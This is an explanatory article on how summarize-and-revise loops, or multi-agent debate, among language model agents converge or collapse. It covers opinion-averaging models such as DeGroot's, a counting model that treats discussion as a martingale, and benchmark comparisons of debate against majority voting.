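# How Summarize-and-Revise Loops Among Language Model Agents Converge or Collapse

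## What a summarize-and-revise loop is, and what converging or collapsing means

A language model agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions and keeps its own record of what it has read and written. In a summarize-and-revise loop, several agents answer the same question, then each repeatedly reads the others' answers, or a summary of them, and revises its own. Researchers have tried these loops on school mathematics, medical exam questions, program code and moral dilemmas. They hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes, so that a group does better than a single model without anyone having to train a new one.

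Research papers usually call the procedure multi-agent debate. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of the term. Some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer, some do not, and some want opposing sides and a judge. In the broadest sense, which covers all of these, debate is any loop in which several agents read one another's answers before revising, even if they don't argue against each other.

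### From first answers to a final answer

The agents begin apart. Each gets the question alone, and since a language model picks its words partly at random, five copies of one model can return different answers. These answers then go into a record for the others to read. Most designs simply paste in the full text. Motger and colleagues found this in 86.1% of the 151 designs they catalogued, against 10.6% in which agents read a compressed version. The agent that writes such a summary is the aggregator. (Summarizers turn up in 21.9% of the designs, about twice as often, since the role can also mean condensing the discussion for whoever makes the final decision.)

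In the revision step, each agent reads the question again, along with the record, and writes a new answer. A round is one pass in which every agent revises once, but studies number rounds differently. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) calls the independent answers round 1, while *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) calls them round 0, so "three rounds" means two revisions in the first paper and three in the second.

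A summarize-and-revise loop needs a stopping rule because the agents seldom end it themselves. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) sorted the contents of 41,330 exchanges between Qwen2.5 agents and found that, on average, under 5% of messages stated outright that an answer stands unchanged. The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. Another is to stop once enough agents agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared rules that require agreement from more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents. In some designs, a judge decides whether to continue. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) instead proposes a statistical test on the agents' agreement, with a cap of eight rounds.

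The final answer comes either from a vote among the agents or from one agent that writes it. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a version of the second method, in which a new, neutral agent reads every agent's final reasoning and writes its own answer. With small Llama 3 agents, Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting did 13.2% better than consensus rules on reasoning tasks, while consensus rules did 2.8% better than voting on knowledge tasks.

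Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the loop into symbols. Let x be the question and y(i, 0) the first answer of agent i. At round t the agent reads R(i, t), the set of answers that it and its neighbours gave at round t − 1, and produces

y(i, t) = D(x; R(i, t)),

where D stands for one pass of reading and revising. After T rounds a voting function V picks the most common of the N answers y(1, T), …, y(N, T). An aggregator adds one more function, S, between the answers and their readers: the agents see S(R), a text of limited length, in place of R. Whatever S leaves out, an agent can recover only from the question, from its own earlier answer if the design shows it that, or by working it out again.

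### The main forms

The smallest loop is self-refinement, in which a single model revises its own previous answer. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested the standard version with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The model writes a draft, then writes feedback that should name a concrete fault and a concrete fix, and then rewrites the draft with the feedback and all earlier drafts in context. The loop ends when the feedback indicates that nothing needs fixing, or after four iterations. It improved style a lot but mathematics hardly at all. GPT-4's preference score on dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on maths problems rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback step was the problem in maths, where ChatGPT's feedback said that everything looked good on 94% of the problems.

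Debate uses other agents to find the faults. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later studies follow. Usually three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo answered a question separately. Each copy then received the other two answers, pasted one after the other, and was asked to use them as additional advice and update its response. Most experiments ran for two rounds. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

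Pasting in the other agents' answers makes prompts longer as the group grows. For debates with five or more agents, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT condense those answers into a single summary, which each agent received instead. This also raised accuracy. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, later added a summary to every round and took a majority vote at the end. They also report a gain, which they attribute to removing redundant material.

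*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer design, Parallel-Distill-Refine, that carries only the summary from one round to the next. A model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a summary of limited length, and starts the next round from the question and that summary. A run might use eight drafts, then four, then a single final one. With one draft per round and no summary, the procedure is the same as self-refinement. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, Parallel-Distill-Refine beat a single long chain of reasoning by 11% on the 2024 problems and 9% on the 2025 problems, with the same number of tokens along the path to the final answer.

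Loops also differ in topology, meaning which agents read which others. In a decentralized debate, every agent reads all the others, and Motger and colleagues found this in 72.2% of designs. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only a few of the others. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) reports that sparse debate does as well as full connection or better, with much less computation. In a centralized debate, all answers pass through one agent, which combines them. A loop with an aggregator is centralized even when the other agents are prompted as if they were talking to a group, and a mistake by the aggregator reaches all of them at once.

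### One question through three rounds

Suppose five agents, A to E, work with an aggregator on an invented question. A flight leaves Lisbon at 9:40 a.m. and takes an hour and twenty minutes to reach Madrid. What time is it in Madrid when it lands? The right answer is 12:00, because the plane lands at 11:00 Lisbon time and Madrid is an hour ahead. An agent that forgets the time zone will answer 11:00, and one that shifts the clock the wrong way will answer 10:00.

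| | A | B | C | D | E | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 11:00 | 10:00 | 12:00 |
| After round 1 | 12:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| After round 2 | 12:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| After round 3 | 12:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |

In its first summary, the aggregator writes that all agents find that the flight lands at 11:00 Lisbon time, but that they disagree on whether to adjust for time zones, and in which direction. This is true, but it omits that Madrid is an hour ahead of Lisbon and that three of the five agents had used that fact. B and E now adopt 11:00 as the common ground. The second summary reports that most agents answer 11:00, and C switches to that answer. The third reports a four-to-one split, and no agent changes its answer.

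By the end, the answers have stopped changing, so the loop has converged. It has not reached consensus, since A still answers 12:00, and the majority answer, 11:00, is wrong. If A had switched too, the agents would have reached a wrong consensus. Before round 1, the majority answer was 12:00, which is correct, although the agents disagreed and three of them would later change their answers. The stopping rule alone could have decided the outcome. A simple-majority rule would have accepted 12:00 before any agent revised its answer. A two-thirds rule would have stopped after round 2 with 11:00. A unanimity rule would have kept the loop running until it reached its cap.

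In real loops, too, agents can converge without becoming much more accurate. Du and colleagues noted that nothing guarantees convergence, that their debates typically converged anyway, and that the agents sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. The best recent measurements come from Batra and colleagues, who ran groups of three identical agents on three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). In the control, the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Among groups that disagreed at the start, 94–99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, against about 36% in the control. Accuracy improved little: after three rounds, debate beat a vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points on two of the models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points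 on the third, while unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the control.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence. Batra and colleagues measured how weak by calculating how many independent voters the agents are equivalent to. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong, three agents are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2ρ) independent voters. This equals three when their errors are unrelated and one when they always succeed and fail together. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had divided them, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had reconsidered alone.

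### What a loop can lose

Collapse means that the agents lose something of value over the rounds, most obviously correct answers, as when B and C abandon 12:00. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure this with a vulnerability rate, the share of correct answers that turn wrong when agents revise. It reached 70.0% in the worst of their settings with ten agents of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also measure an oracle gap, which is how often the vote returned a wrong answer although some agent had produced the right one. That gap reached 32.3 percentage points. Revision can also correct wrong answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) isolates 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it merely reconsidered, and when it saw only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166,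 and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

Facts can also disappear, as the time difference does from the first summary. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, call this factual attrition. They split the background of ethical and news questions into single facts, gave different facts to different agents, and checked after each round which facts still appeared in any agent's answer. After three rounds, up to 72% of the facts that mattered for the judgment were gone. The agents read one another's full responses, so facts can disappear even without an aggregator. A group may lose facts and still give the right answer, so a benchmark that scores only answers can easily miss the loss.

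Finally, a loop can lose differing views, which Wan and colleagues call stance homogenization. They measure it by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of agents that take each side. With logarithms to base 2, a three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.97 and a unanimous group has zero. Whether a fall in entropy is bad depends on the question. In the flight example, losing the 10:00 answer does no harm. On a moral or political question where informed people disagree, a loop that turns a three-to-two split into unanimity hides the disagreement, which is part of what a reader wanted to know.

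### The vote a loop has to beat

Asking several agents and taking the majority answer helps even if the agents never talk. If five agents each have an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. A debate that ends in a vote also gets this gain, so comparing it with a single agent overstates the benefit of discussion. Choi and colleagues formalize this by treating a majority vote on the first answers as the same loop with no rounds of discussion (T = 0). The effect of discussion is the difference in accuracy between the debate and that vote.

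Early results suggested that debate beats voting. On arithmetic, Du and colleagues measured 67.0% for one agent, 69.0% for the vote and 81.8% for debate. On grade-school word problems, they measured 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, but with only a hundred problems, the difference between the vote and debate is within the margin of error. Choi and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over seven benchmarks, one agent scored 72%, two rounds of decentralized debate 74%, and the vote 77%. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Debate scored slightly higher than the vote on some of the other benchmarks, including medical questions.

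Comparing the loop with a vote favors the loop, because the loop uses many more model calls. The flight example takes five first answers, fifteen revisions and three summaries, or 23 calls, while the vote needs only five. A fairer test uses the same amount of computation without the discussion, as Batra and colleagues do with their control. Bertalanič and Fortuna made a similar comparison and found that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as agents correcting themselves in isolation, for equal or lower accuracy. A vote works only when identical answers can be counted. Two biographies or two policy memos are never identical, so for such tasks the loop should be compared with the best single draft.

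Researchers explain these loops in four ways. The averaging view is that each agent moves part of the way towards what it reads, so the group settles on a weighted average of its starting opinions. The chance view is that discussion moves agents towards the truth and away from it equally on average, and any gain in accuracy comes from the vote. The shared-bias view is that agents built on the same model favour the same answers and defer to one another, so discussion reinforces those answers whether or not they are correct. The repair view is that a loop improves answers overall whenever revision corrects more of them than it makes wrong.

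## The first view: agents average one another's opinions

If every agent moves towards the others' answers in the same proportions each round, we can use simple algebra to calculate where the group ends up, how fast it gets there and whose opinion counts most. The statistician Morris DeGroot described this rule in 1974 for groups of people. It works on opinions measured on a scale, so for the flight question we would use the probability that each agent gives to 12:00.

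### DeGroot's rule

Write x(t) for the list of the agents' opinions after round t (x no longer stands for the question). Agent i gives the weight W(i, j) to the opinion of agent j, and zero to any agent it doesn't read. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights, including the one on its own opinion, add up to 1. The rule is

x(t + 1) = W x(t),

with the same W in every round. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call this kind of updating naive. In the first round it can be quite sensible: a perfect Bayesian with independent, normally distributed evidence would also take a weighted average, with more weight on the more precise sources. The trouble starts in the second round, when an agent reads opinions that already contain its own and counts them as fresh evidence.

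Averaging usually leads to consensus. If every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through others, then some agent with the lowest opinion reads someone higher, some agent with the highest reads someone lower, and the gap closes over time. The exception is a group whose opinions cycle. Two agents that each replace their opinion with the other's will swap opinions forever, but one agent that gives some weight to its own opinion is enough to stop this. The group reaches consensus from any starting point if and only if some power of W has a column with no zeros, a condition due to Berger and given in *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (Noorazar, 2020). This means that after some number of rounds, at least one agent's starting opinion influences every agent's current opinion.

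For example, suppose three agents start with opinions 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, and the rows of W are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). Agent 1 reads both others, while agents 2 and 3 read only agent 1.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| After round 1 | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| After round 2 | 0.675 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.075 |
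| After round 3 | 0.675 | 0.656 | 0.694 | 0.038 |
| Limit | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0 |

The plain mean of the starting opinions is 0.6, so discussion has pulled the group towards agent 1. To find each agent's influence, suppose the limit is a weighted average s₁x₁(0) + s₂x₂(0) + s₃x₃(0). The group would reach the same limit if it started one round later, from W x(0) instead of x(0). That can hold for all starting opinions only if s = sW. An agent's influence weight is therefore the sum of its readers' influence weights, each multiplied by the attention that reader gives it. Here the solution is s = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so the limit is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.675. Golub and Jackson note that Google's measure of a web page's importance has the same form. They also note that influence is proportional to the number of neighbors when reading is mutual and every agent splits its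 attention equally among its neighbors.

The eigenvalues of W determine how fast the agents converge. An eigenvalue is a number by which W stretches or shrinks a particular pattern of opinions without changing its shape. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and 0. The pattern with eigenvalue 1 is the consensus itself, which averaging doesn't change. The pattern with eigenvalue 0 disappears in the first round, which is why the gap drops from 0.6 to 0.15. The remaining difference, between agents 2 and 3, halves every round. In larger groups, the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, λ₂, determines the rate of convergence in the late rounds, and the time to consensus grows roughly as −1/log |λ₂|. Disagreement halves in one round when λ₂ is 0.5, but takes between six and seven rounds to halve when λ₂ is 0.9, which is longer than most debates run. Groups made up of cliques whose members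 mostly read one another have a λ₂ close to 1.

### Agents that hold on, and agents that don't listen

DeGroot's rule makes an agent forget where it started. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed this in 1990 by letting each agent return in every round to its first opinion. In Noorazar's notation,

x(t + 1) = D W x(t) + (I − D) x(0),

where I is the identity matrix and D holds each agent's susceptibility, a number from 0 (never moves) to 1 (no attachment, as in DeGroot's rule). If every agent keeps some attachment, the opinions settle at

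x* = (I − DW)⁻¹ (I − D) x(0).

If all three agents in the example have a susceptibility of 0.8, their opinions settle at 0.72, 0.58 and 0.68. They still disagree, and more rounds won't change that. Each agent's final opinion is its own weighted average of the first opinions, so Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, define an agent's influence as the weight of its first opinion in the group's mean final opinion. For agent 1 that weight is about 0.47, a little less than under DeGroot's rule.

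Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, examined another source of disagreement, in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own. In the simplest version, an agent takes the plain average of all opinions within a distance r of its own, itself included:

xᵢ(t + 1) = the mean of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ r.

The weights now change as opinions move, so there is no fixed W and no single eigenvalue. A small difference in r can change the outcome. Suppose three agents start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. With r = 0.2, no agent hears another, and the opinions stay where they are. With r = 0.3, the agent at 0.6 hears both of the others and they hear it, so all three reach 0.6 after two rounds. If that agent had started at 0.8 instead, it and the agent at 0.9 would have met at 0.85, and the third would have stayed at 0.3. Separate clusters like these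 are typical when r is small. In a related model in which agents meet in pairs, Noorazar reports roughly 1/(2r) clusters for opinions between 0 and 1.

### No opinion leaves the starting range

Under all three rules, every opinion stays within the range of the starting opinions. Let m and M be the lowest and highest starting opinions, and suppose that every opinion at round t lies between them. Each rule makes an agent's next opinion an average of current opinions and perhaps its own first one, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the next opinion also lies between m and M. Since this is true of the starting opinions, it is true in every round.

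The range from m to M is the convex hull of the starting opinions. When the agents choose among several answers, the same argument applies to the probability of each answer separately. If every agent starts by giving an answer zero probability, its probability stays at zero. Agents that only average can therefore choose among their starting answers and blend their confidence, but they can't produce an idea that none of them had. This means averaging doesn't describe a group that works out a new answer by combining two half-right arguments.

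Averaging can still overturn a majority. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and two agents give the right one a probability of 0.45 while a third gives it 0.95. The right answer would lose a vote 2 to 1. With equal weights, though, averaging brings the agents to about 0.62 in its favor, because the average reflects how confident each agent is.

The proof requires non-negative weights. Razaq and Altafini study groups with negative weights, in which an agent moves away from another agent's opinion. The bound does not hold for these groups.

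### When an averaging group finds the truth

The consensus may still be wrong. Golub and Jackson suppose that each agent starts with the true value μ plus an independent error with mean zero, and that no agent's starting opinion is close to perfect. As the group grows, the consensus converges to μ if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

The argument is the same as for the law of large numbers. The final opinion is right on average, and its variance is the sum of sᵢ²σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of agent i's error. Because the influence weights sᵢ add up to 1, the sum of their squares is at most the largest weight. If the largest weight shrinks to zero as the group grows, so does the variance. If instead one agent keeps a weight of at least c however large the group becomes, its error always adds at least c²σᵢ² to the variance.

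The attention an agent receives directly is a poor guide to whether it has such a share. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, every agent listens only to itself and a leader, while the leader listens a little to everyone. If each follower gives the leader a tenth of its attention, and the leader splits a tenth of its own among the followers, the leader's influence weight is 0.5, whether there are ten followers or ten thousand. An agent's influence depends on the attention it receives relative to the attention it gives back. A loop with an aggregator at its center has much the same shape. The speed of agreement is also a poor guide to its accuracy. If everyone copies one agent, the group agrees after a single round, but it adopts that agent's error. A large group gets to the truth, though very slowly, if everyone gives almost all its weight to itself and spreads the rest evenly.

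Loops usually have three to ten agents, so the large-group result is of limited use by itself. For a small group, Razaq and Altafini compare the variance of the final opinion directly with that of the plain mean. If the three agents in the example are equally accurate, discussion makes the group slightly worse, with a variance 0.375 times that of a single agent, against 0.333 for the plain mean. If agent 1's error has half the variance of the others', the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 are the best possible, since the best weights are proportional to 1/σᵢ². So discussion by averaging beats a plain mean only when the more accurate agents have more influence.

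The assumption of independent errors is weak for language models, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If every agent's error includes the same component, any weighted average leaves that component unchanged, because the weights add up to 1, and adding more copies doesn't reduce it.

### How well the rules fit language models

The best evidence that agents average one another's opinions comes from fitting these rules to recorded discussions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) does this for several families of language models, in both decentralized and centralized groups. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule fit the discussions closely, and opinions usually stopped changing in under ten rounds. The paper also cites earlier work in which DeGroot's rule alone did not fit.

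Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, had five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds. Each agent read all the others and stated its probability for every option. The models were GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5 (14 and 72 billion parameters). The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), CommonsenseQA, and BBQ (social bias). The Friedkin-Johnsen rule again fitted well, with a mean squared error of about 0.002 on the probabilities, but the fitted weights and attachments varied widely between questions.

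That variation matters for accuracy. With fixed weights, a discussion is only a roundabout way of computing one weighted average, which a few lines of code could compute without any discussion. If the weights depend on the question q, the result is

b*(q) = π₁(q) s₁(q) + … + πₙ(q) sₙ(q),

where sⱼ(q) is agent j's first belief and πⱼ(q) its influence weight on that question. This is the form of a mixture of experts, a design in which a gating network decides for each input how much each of several models should count. In a debate nobody has trained the gate, and it emerges from the way the agents respond to one another.

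Whether such a gate helps depends on a trade-off between favoring the more accurate agent and keeping the benefit of averaging. For squared error, the loss of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the agents' losses minus the weighted variance of their answers. Suppose the truth is 1 and two agents say 0.9 and 0.3. Their losses are 0.01 and 0.49, or 0.25 on average, but the loss of their mean, 0.6, is only 0.16. If the final answer is instead one agent's, it must come from the better agent about 69% of the time to match that loss on average.

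On MMLU-Pro, the agents seem to have picked well enough. The researchers tried each of the three models with four kinds of prompt, and discussion was more accurate than the average of the agents' first beliefs in all twelve combinations, by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. It also beat the best fixed weights in eleven of the twelve. On CommonsenseQA, discussion beat the average of first beliefs in five combinations, lost in six and tied in one. Most of these differences are within the margins of error, but an improvement in all twelve combinations on MMLU-Pro is unlikely to be due to chance.

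Confident agents had most of the influence. Bause and colleagues measured confidence by how sharply an agent's first belief favored one option, and found that an agent's confidence relative to the others predicted its influence better than its absolute confidence did. Relative confidence and a few other measures, such as whether the agent started on the group's side, identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Accurate agents also tended to have more influence, but that link was weaker. A gate that favors confident agents works as long as those agents are usually right, but it can do worse than a plain average when they are wrong.

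The agents almost always reached consensus, but under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, agents with some attachment to different first opinions should go on disagreeing. One possible explanation is that a single agent stayed attached to its first opinion while the others did not. Abedini and colleagues show that one immovable agent among agents with no attachment brings them all to its opinion, and Bause and colleagues found that a few stubborn agents held most of the influence. The rule's good fit should also be treated with some caution, because five agents have 25 free parameters in total, refitted for each question, and a rule with that many parameters can fit many different patterns of opinion change.

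Longer discussions are a stricter test. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss for twenty rounds what kind of person "Noah" is, a topic made up so that the models would have no prior knowledge of it. The agents began with stances from strongly positive to strongly negative. A separate model scored the sentiment of every message, and the researchers fitted both rules to the scores. They showed each agent only the latest messages, including its own, when testing DeGroot's rule, and kept the agent's first message in the prompt throughout when testing the Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

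| Model (five copies) | Error, DeGroot | Error, Friedkin-Johnsen | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.009 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.107 | 0.277 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.328 | 0.567 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.468 | 0.978 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Large | 1.103 | 1.653 | 0.98 |

The errors are totals over the whole discussion. If they are sums of squares, which is what the fitting minimizes, DeGroot's rule misses DeepSeek V3's next opinion by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mistral Large's by about 0.11. The rule therefore fits DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly but Mistral Large badly, and He and colleagues suspect that Mistral Large combines opinions differently. The Friedkin-Johnsen errors are higher throughout, even though DeGroot's rule is a special case of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, because the two columns come from different conversations with different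 prompts.

This is decent support for averaging as a description of how opinions move, at least for models of the 2024 generation. It has no bearing on accuracy, since there is no correct opinion about Noah. It also doesn't show that language models are inherently attached to their first opinions, because the researchers showed them those opinions again every round. The researchers also ran a mixed group with one agent from each model, and concluded that agents with extreme views tended to ignore views far from their own, as in Hegselmann and Krause's model. The estimates are shaky on this point, since the strongly negative Llama 3.3 gave the strongly positive DeepSeek V3 no weight in one conversation but a weight of 0.27 in the other.

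### What would count against averaging

If the weights can take any value on any question, averaging can explain nearly every discussion that stays inside the convex hull. It becomes testable once the weights come from something measured beforehand, such as the topology, the agents' confidence or the first few rounds. It then makes these predictions:

- Under DeGroot's rule, disagreement shrinks by a constant factor per round once the first rounds are over, and λ₂, calculated from the weights, gives that factor. Groups made up of cliques take longer.
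- No final opinion lies outside the range of the starting opinions, and no answer wins that every agent had ruled out at the start. This holds for all three rules, so one reliable exception would count against all of them.
- If an experimenter shifts one agent's starting opinion by some amount and keeps the weights the same, the group's final mean shifts by that amount times the agent's influence weight, whatever the others think. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule, the same shift may do nothing or may join two clusters.
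- An agent gains influence when more agents read it, even if its answers are no better.
- Agents that see their first answer again in every round end up further apart than agents that don't.
- Two groups with the same starting opinions and the same weights end in the same place, whether those opinions are true or false. If groups drift towards the correct answer when confidence and topology are equal, the agents must be responding to the arguments as well as to the opinions.
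- Adding agents improves accuracy only as long as their errors are at least partly independent and no single agent keeps a large influence weight.

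## The second view: discussion adds chance, and the vote does the work

An agent that gives 12:00 a probability of 0.6 will still answer 11:00 or 10:00 four times out of ten. The averaging rules leave out this randomness because they let agents read one another's probabilities. In most debates, agents read only the answers the others happened to give. Choi and colleagues modeled this randomness and used the model to prove the central claim of the chance view, under certain assumptions.

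### Agents that count answers

Each agent in the model keeps a count for every possible answer. The starting counts represent its leaning before any discussion. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities that add up to 1, and then picks an answer with those probabilities. Averaged over these draws, the chance of each answer is its share of the counts. In the next round, the agent adds one to the matching count for each answer it can read, including its own, and then answers again.

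Suppose five identical agents discuss the flight question and read one another's answers. Each starts with three counts for 12:00, one for 11:00 and one for 10:00, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If three of them answer 12:00, everyone's count for 12:00 rises to six out of ten, and the chance stays at 60%. If four do, it rises to 70%, and if only two do, it falls to 50%. The model is related to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour.

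### Why average accuracy stays where it was

Let c be an agent's count for the right answer and C the total of its counts, so that its chance of answering correctly is p = c/C. The agent reads m answers, of which k are right. Its new chance is

p′ = (c + k) / (C + m).

Only k is random. Each agent j that it reads is right with probability pⱼ, so the expected value of k is the sum of these probabilities. Now suppose that they average out to p, the reader's own chance. The expected value of k is then mp, and since c = pC,

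E[p′] = (pC + pm) / (C + m) = p.

The process is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present value. A particular debate can go well or badly, but debate doesn't change the value on average.

The middle step of the proof needs symmetry, meaning that an agent's chance of being right must equal the average chance of the agents it reads. Choi and colleagues show that this holds for identical agents that all read one another, for agents that read only themselves (as in self-refinement), and for separate cliques of identical agents. It can fail when agents sit in a ring and read only their neighbours and themselves. If four such agents each start with two counts, one of them for the right answer, and only agent 1 answers correctly, agent 3 on the far side doesn't see that answer. Its chance of being right drops to 0.2, while the others have 0.4, so it can now expect to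 gain from reading its neighbours.

That exception barely helps debate. If all agents start with the same counts, each round is expected to add right and wrong counts in the proportion already there. Each agent's chance of answering correctly, as expected before anyone answers, therefore stays at its starting value whatever the topology. Average accuracy can rise only if the more accurate agents have more influence or if agents respond differently to right and wrong answers.

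The model resembles the averaging view because an agent's expected new chance is a weighted average of its own chance and its neighbours', as in DeGroot's rule. The actual new chance varies randomly around that average. The weight on the agent's own chance grows as its counts increase, so early rounds change it most.

### What the vote gains and discussion gives back

Voting does better than a single agent because it amplifies small advantages. Let p be the chance of the right answer, r the chance of the most likely wrong one, and Δ = p − r the margin between them. If N identical agents answer independently, there are K possible answers, and N is greater than K/Δ², then Choi and colleagues prove that

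P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

As the group grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one, even when agents are right much less than half the time. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, a larger group picks it more reliably.

The formula is of little use for groups of realistic size. With two answers and chances of 60% and 40%, it applies only to groups of more than 50 agents, and at 200 agents it guarantees only 63%. For five agents, the exact figure of 68% given earlier is more useful.

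Discussion can lower that figure without making any agent less accurate. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and always give the same answer, their vote is also right 60% of the time. Voting added eight points because the agents made different errors, which let the others outvote them, and agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same errors.

In the counting model, discussion lowers the vote's accuracy only modestly. If each of five agents starts with three counts for the right answer and two for a single wrong one, one round of discussion lowers the accuracy of their vote from 68.3% to 66.7%, and many more rounds lower it to about 65%. It doesn't fall to 60%, a single agent's accuracy, because the agents keep drawing their answers separately. Real agents copy one another more than the model's agents do, and in Batra and colleagues' debates nearly every divided group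 ended up unanimous.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the theorem to answers that are correlated. If ρ is the largest correlation between two agents' choices, N agents are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and the upper bound on the vote's error rises as this number shrinks. The formula has the same form as Batra and colleagues' calculation for three agents. For five agents with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 1.7.

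### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested the idea with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school word problems, medical exams, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two replies is more helpful or harmless.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
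| Vote on first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Decentralized debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Decentralized debate, 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Decentralized debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse debate, 3 rounds | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |

The vote scored highest with both models, longer debates did worse than shorter ones, and centralized debates did worse still. After five rounds, Qwen's decentralized debate had fallen back to near the accuracy of a single agent, the level the theory predicts for a group that has become unanimous, while Llama's stayed well above single-agent accuracy.

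With Qwen, the vote's average lead over two rounds of decentralized debate comes entirely from arithmetic. On the five benchmarks outside mathematics, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote still led on those five, 66.1% to 64.7%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that voting produces most of the gain, but not the claim that discussion never adds anything.

It also suggests why Du and colleagues found the opposite on word problems. When Choi and colleagues extracted Qwen's answers with the earlier method, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from making answers easier for a program to extract rather than from making them better.

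Larger models gave similar results with smaller gaps. With five copies of Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on word problems and decentralized debate scored 93.7% to 94.0%, depending on the number of rounds. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the two methods differed by at most 1.6 points, and debate was slightly ahead on common sense.

Choi and colleagues also gave five Qwen2.5-7B agents different personas, such as doctor, lawyer and programmer. On word problems, voting scored 93.7% and two rounds of decentralized debate scored 80.3%. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. All five agents ran on the same model, so the test doesn't show what happens when agents are trained differently.

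### Is average accuracy really flat?

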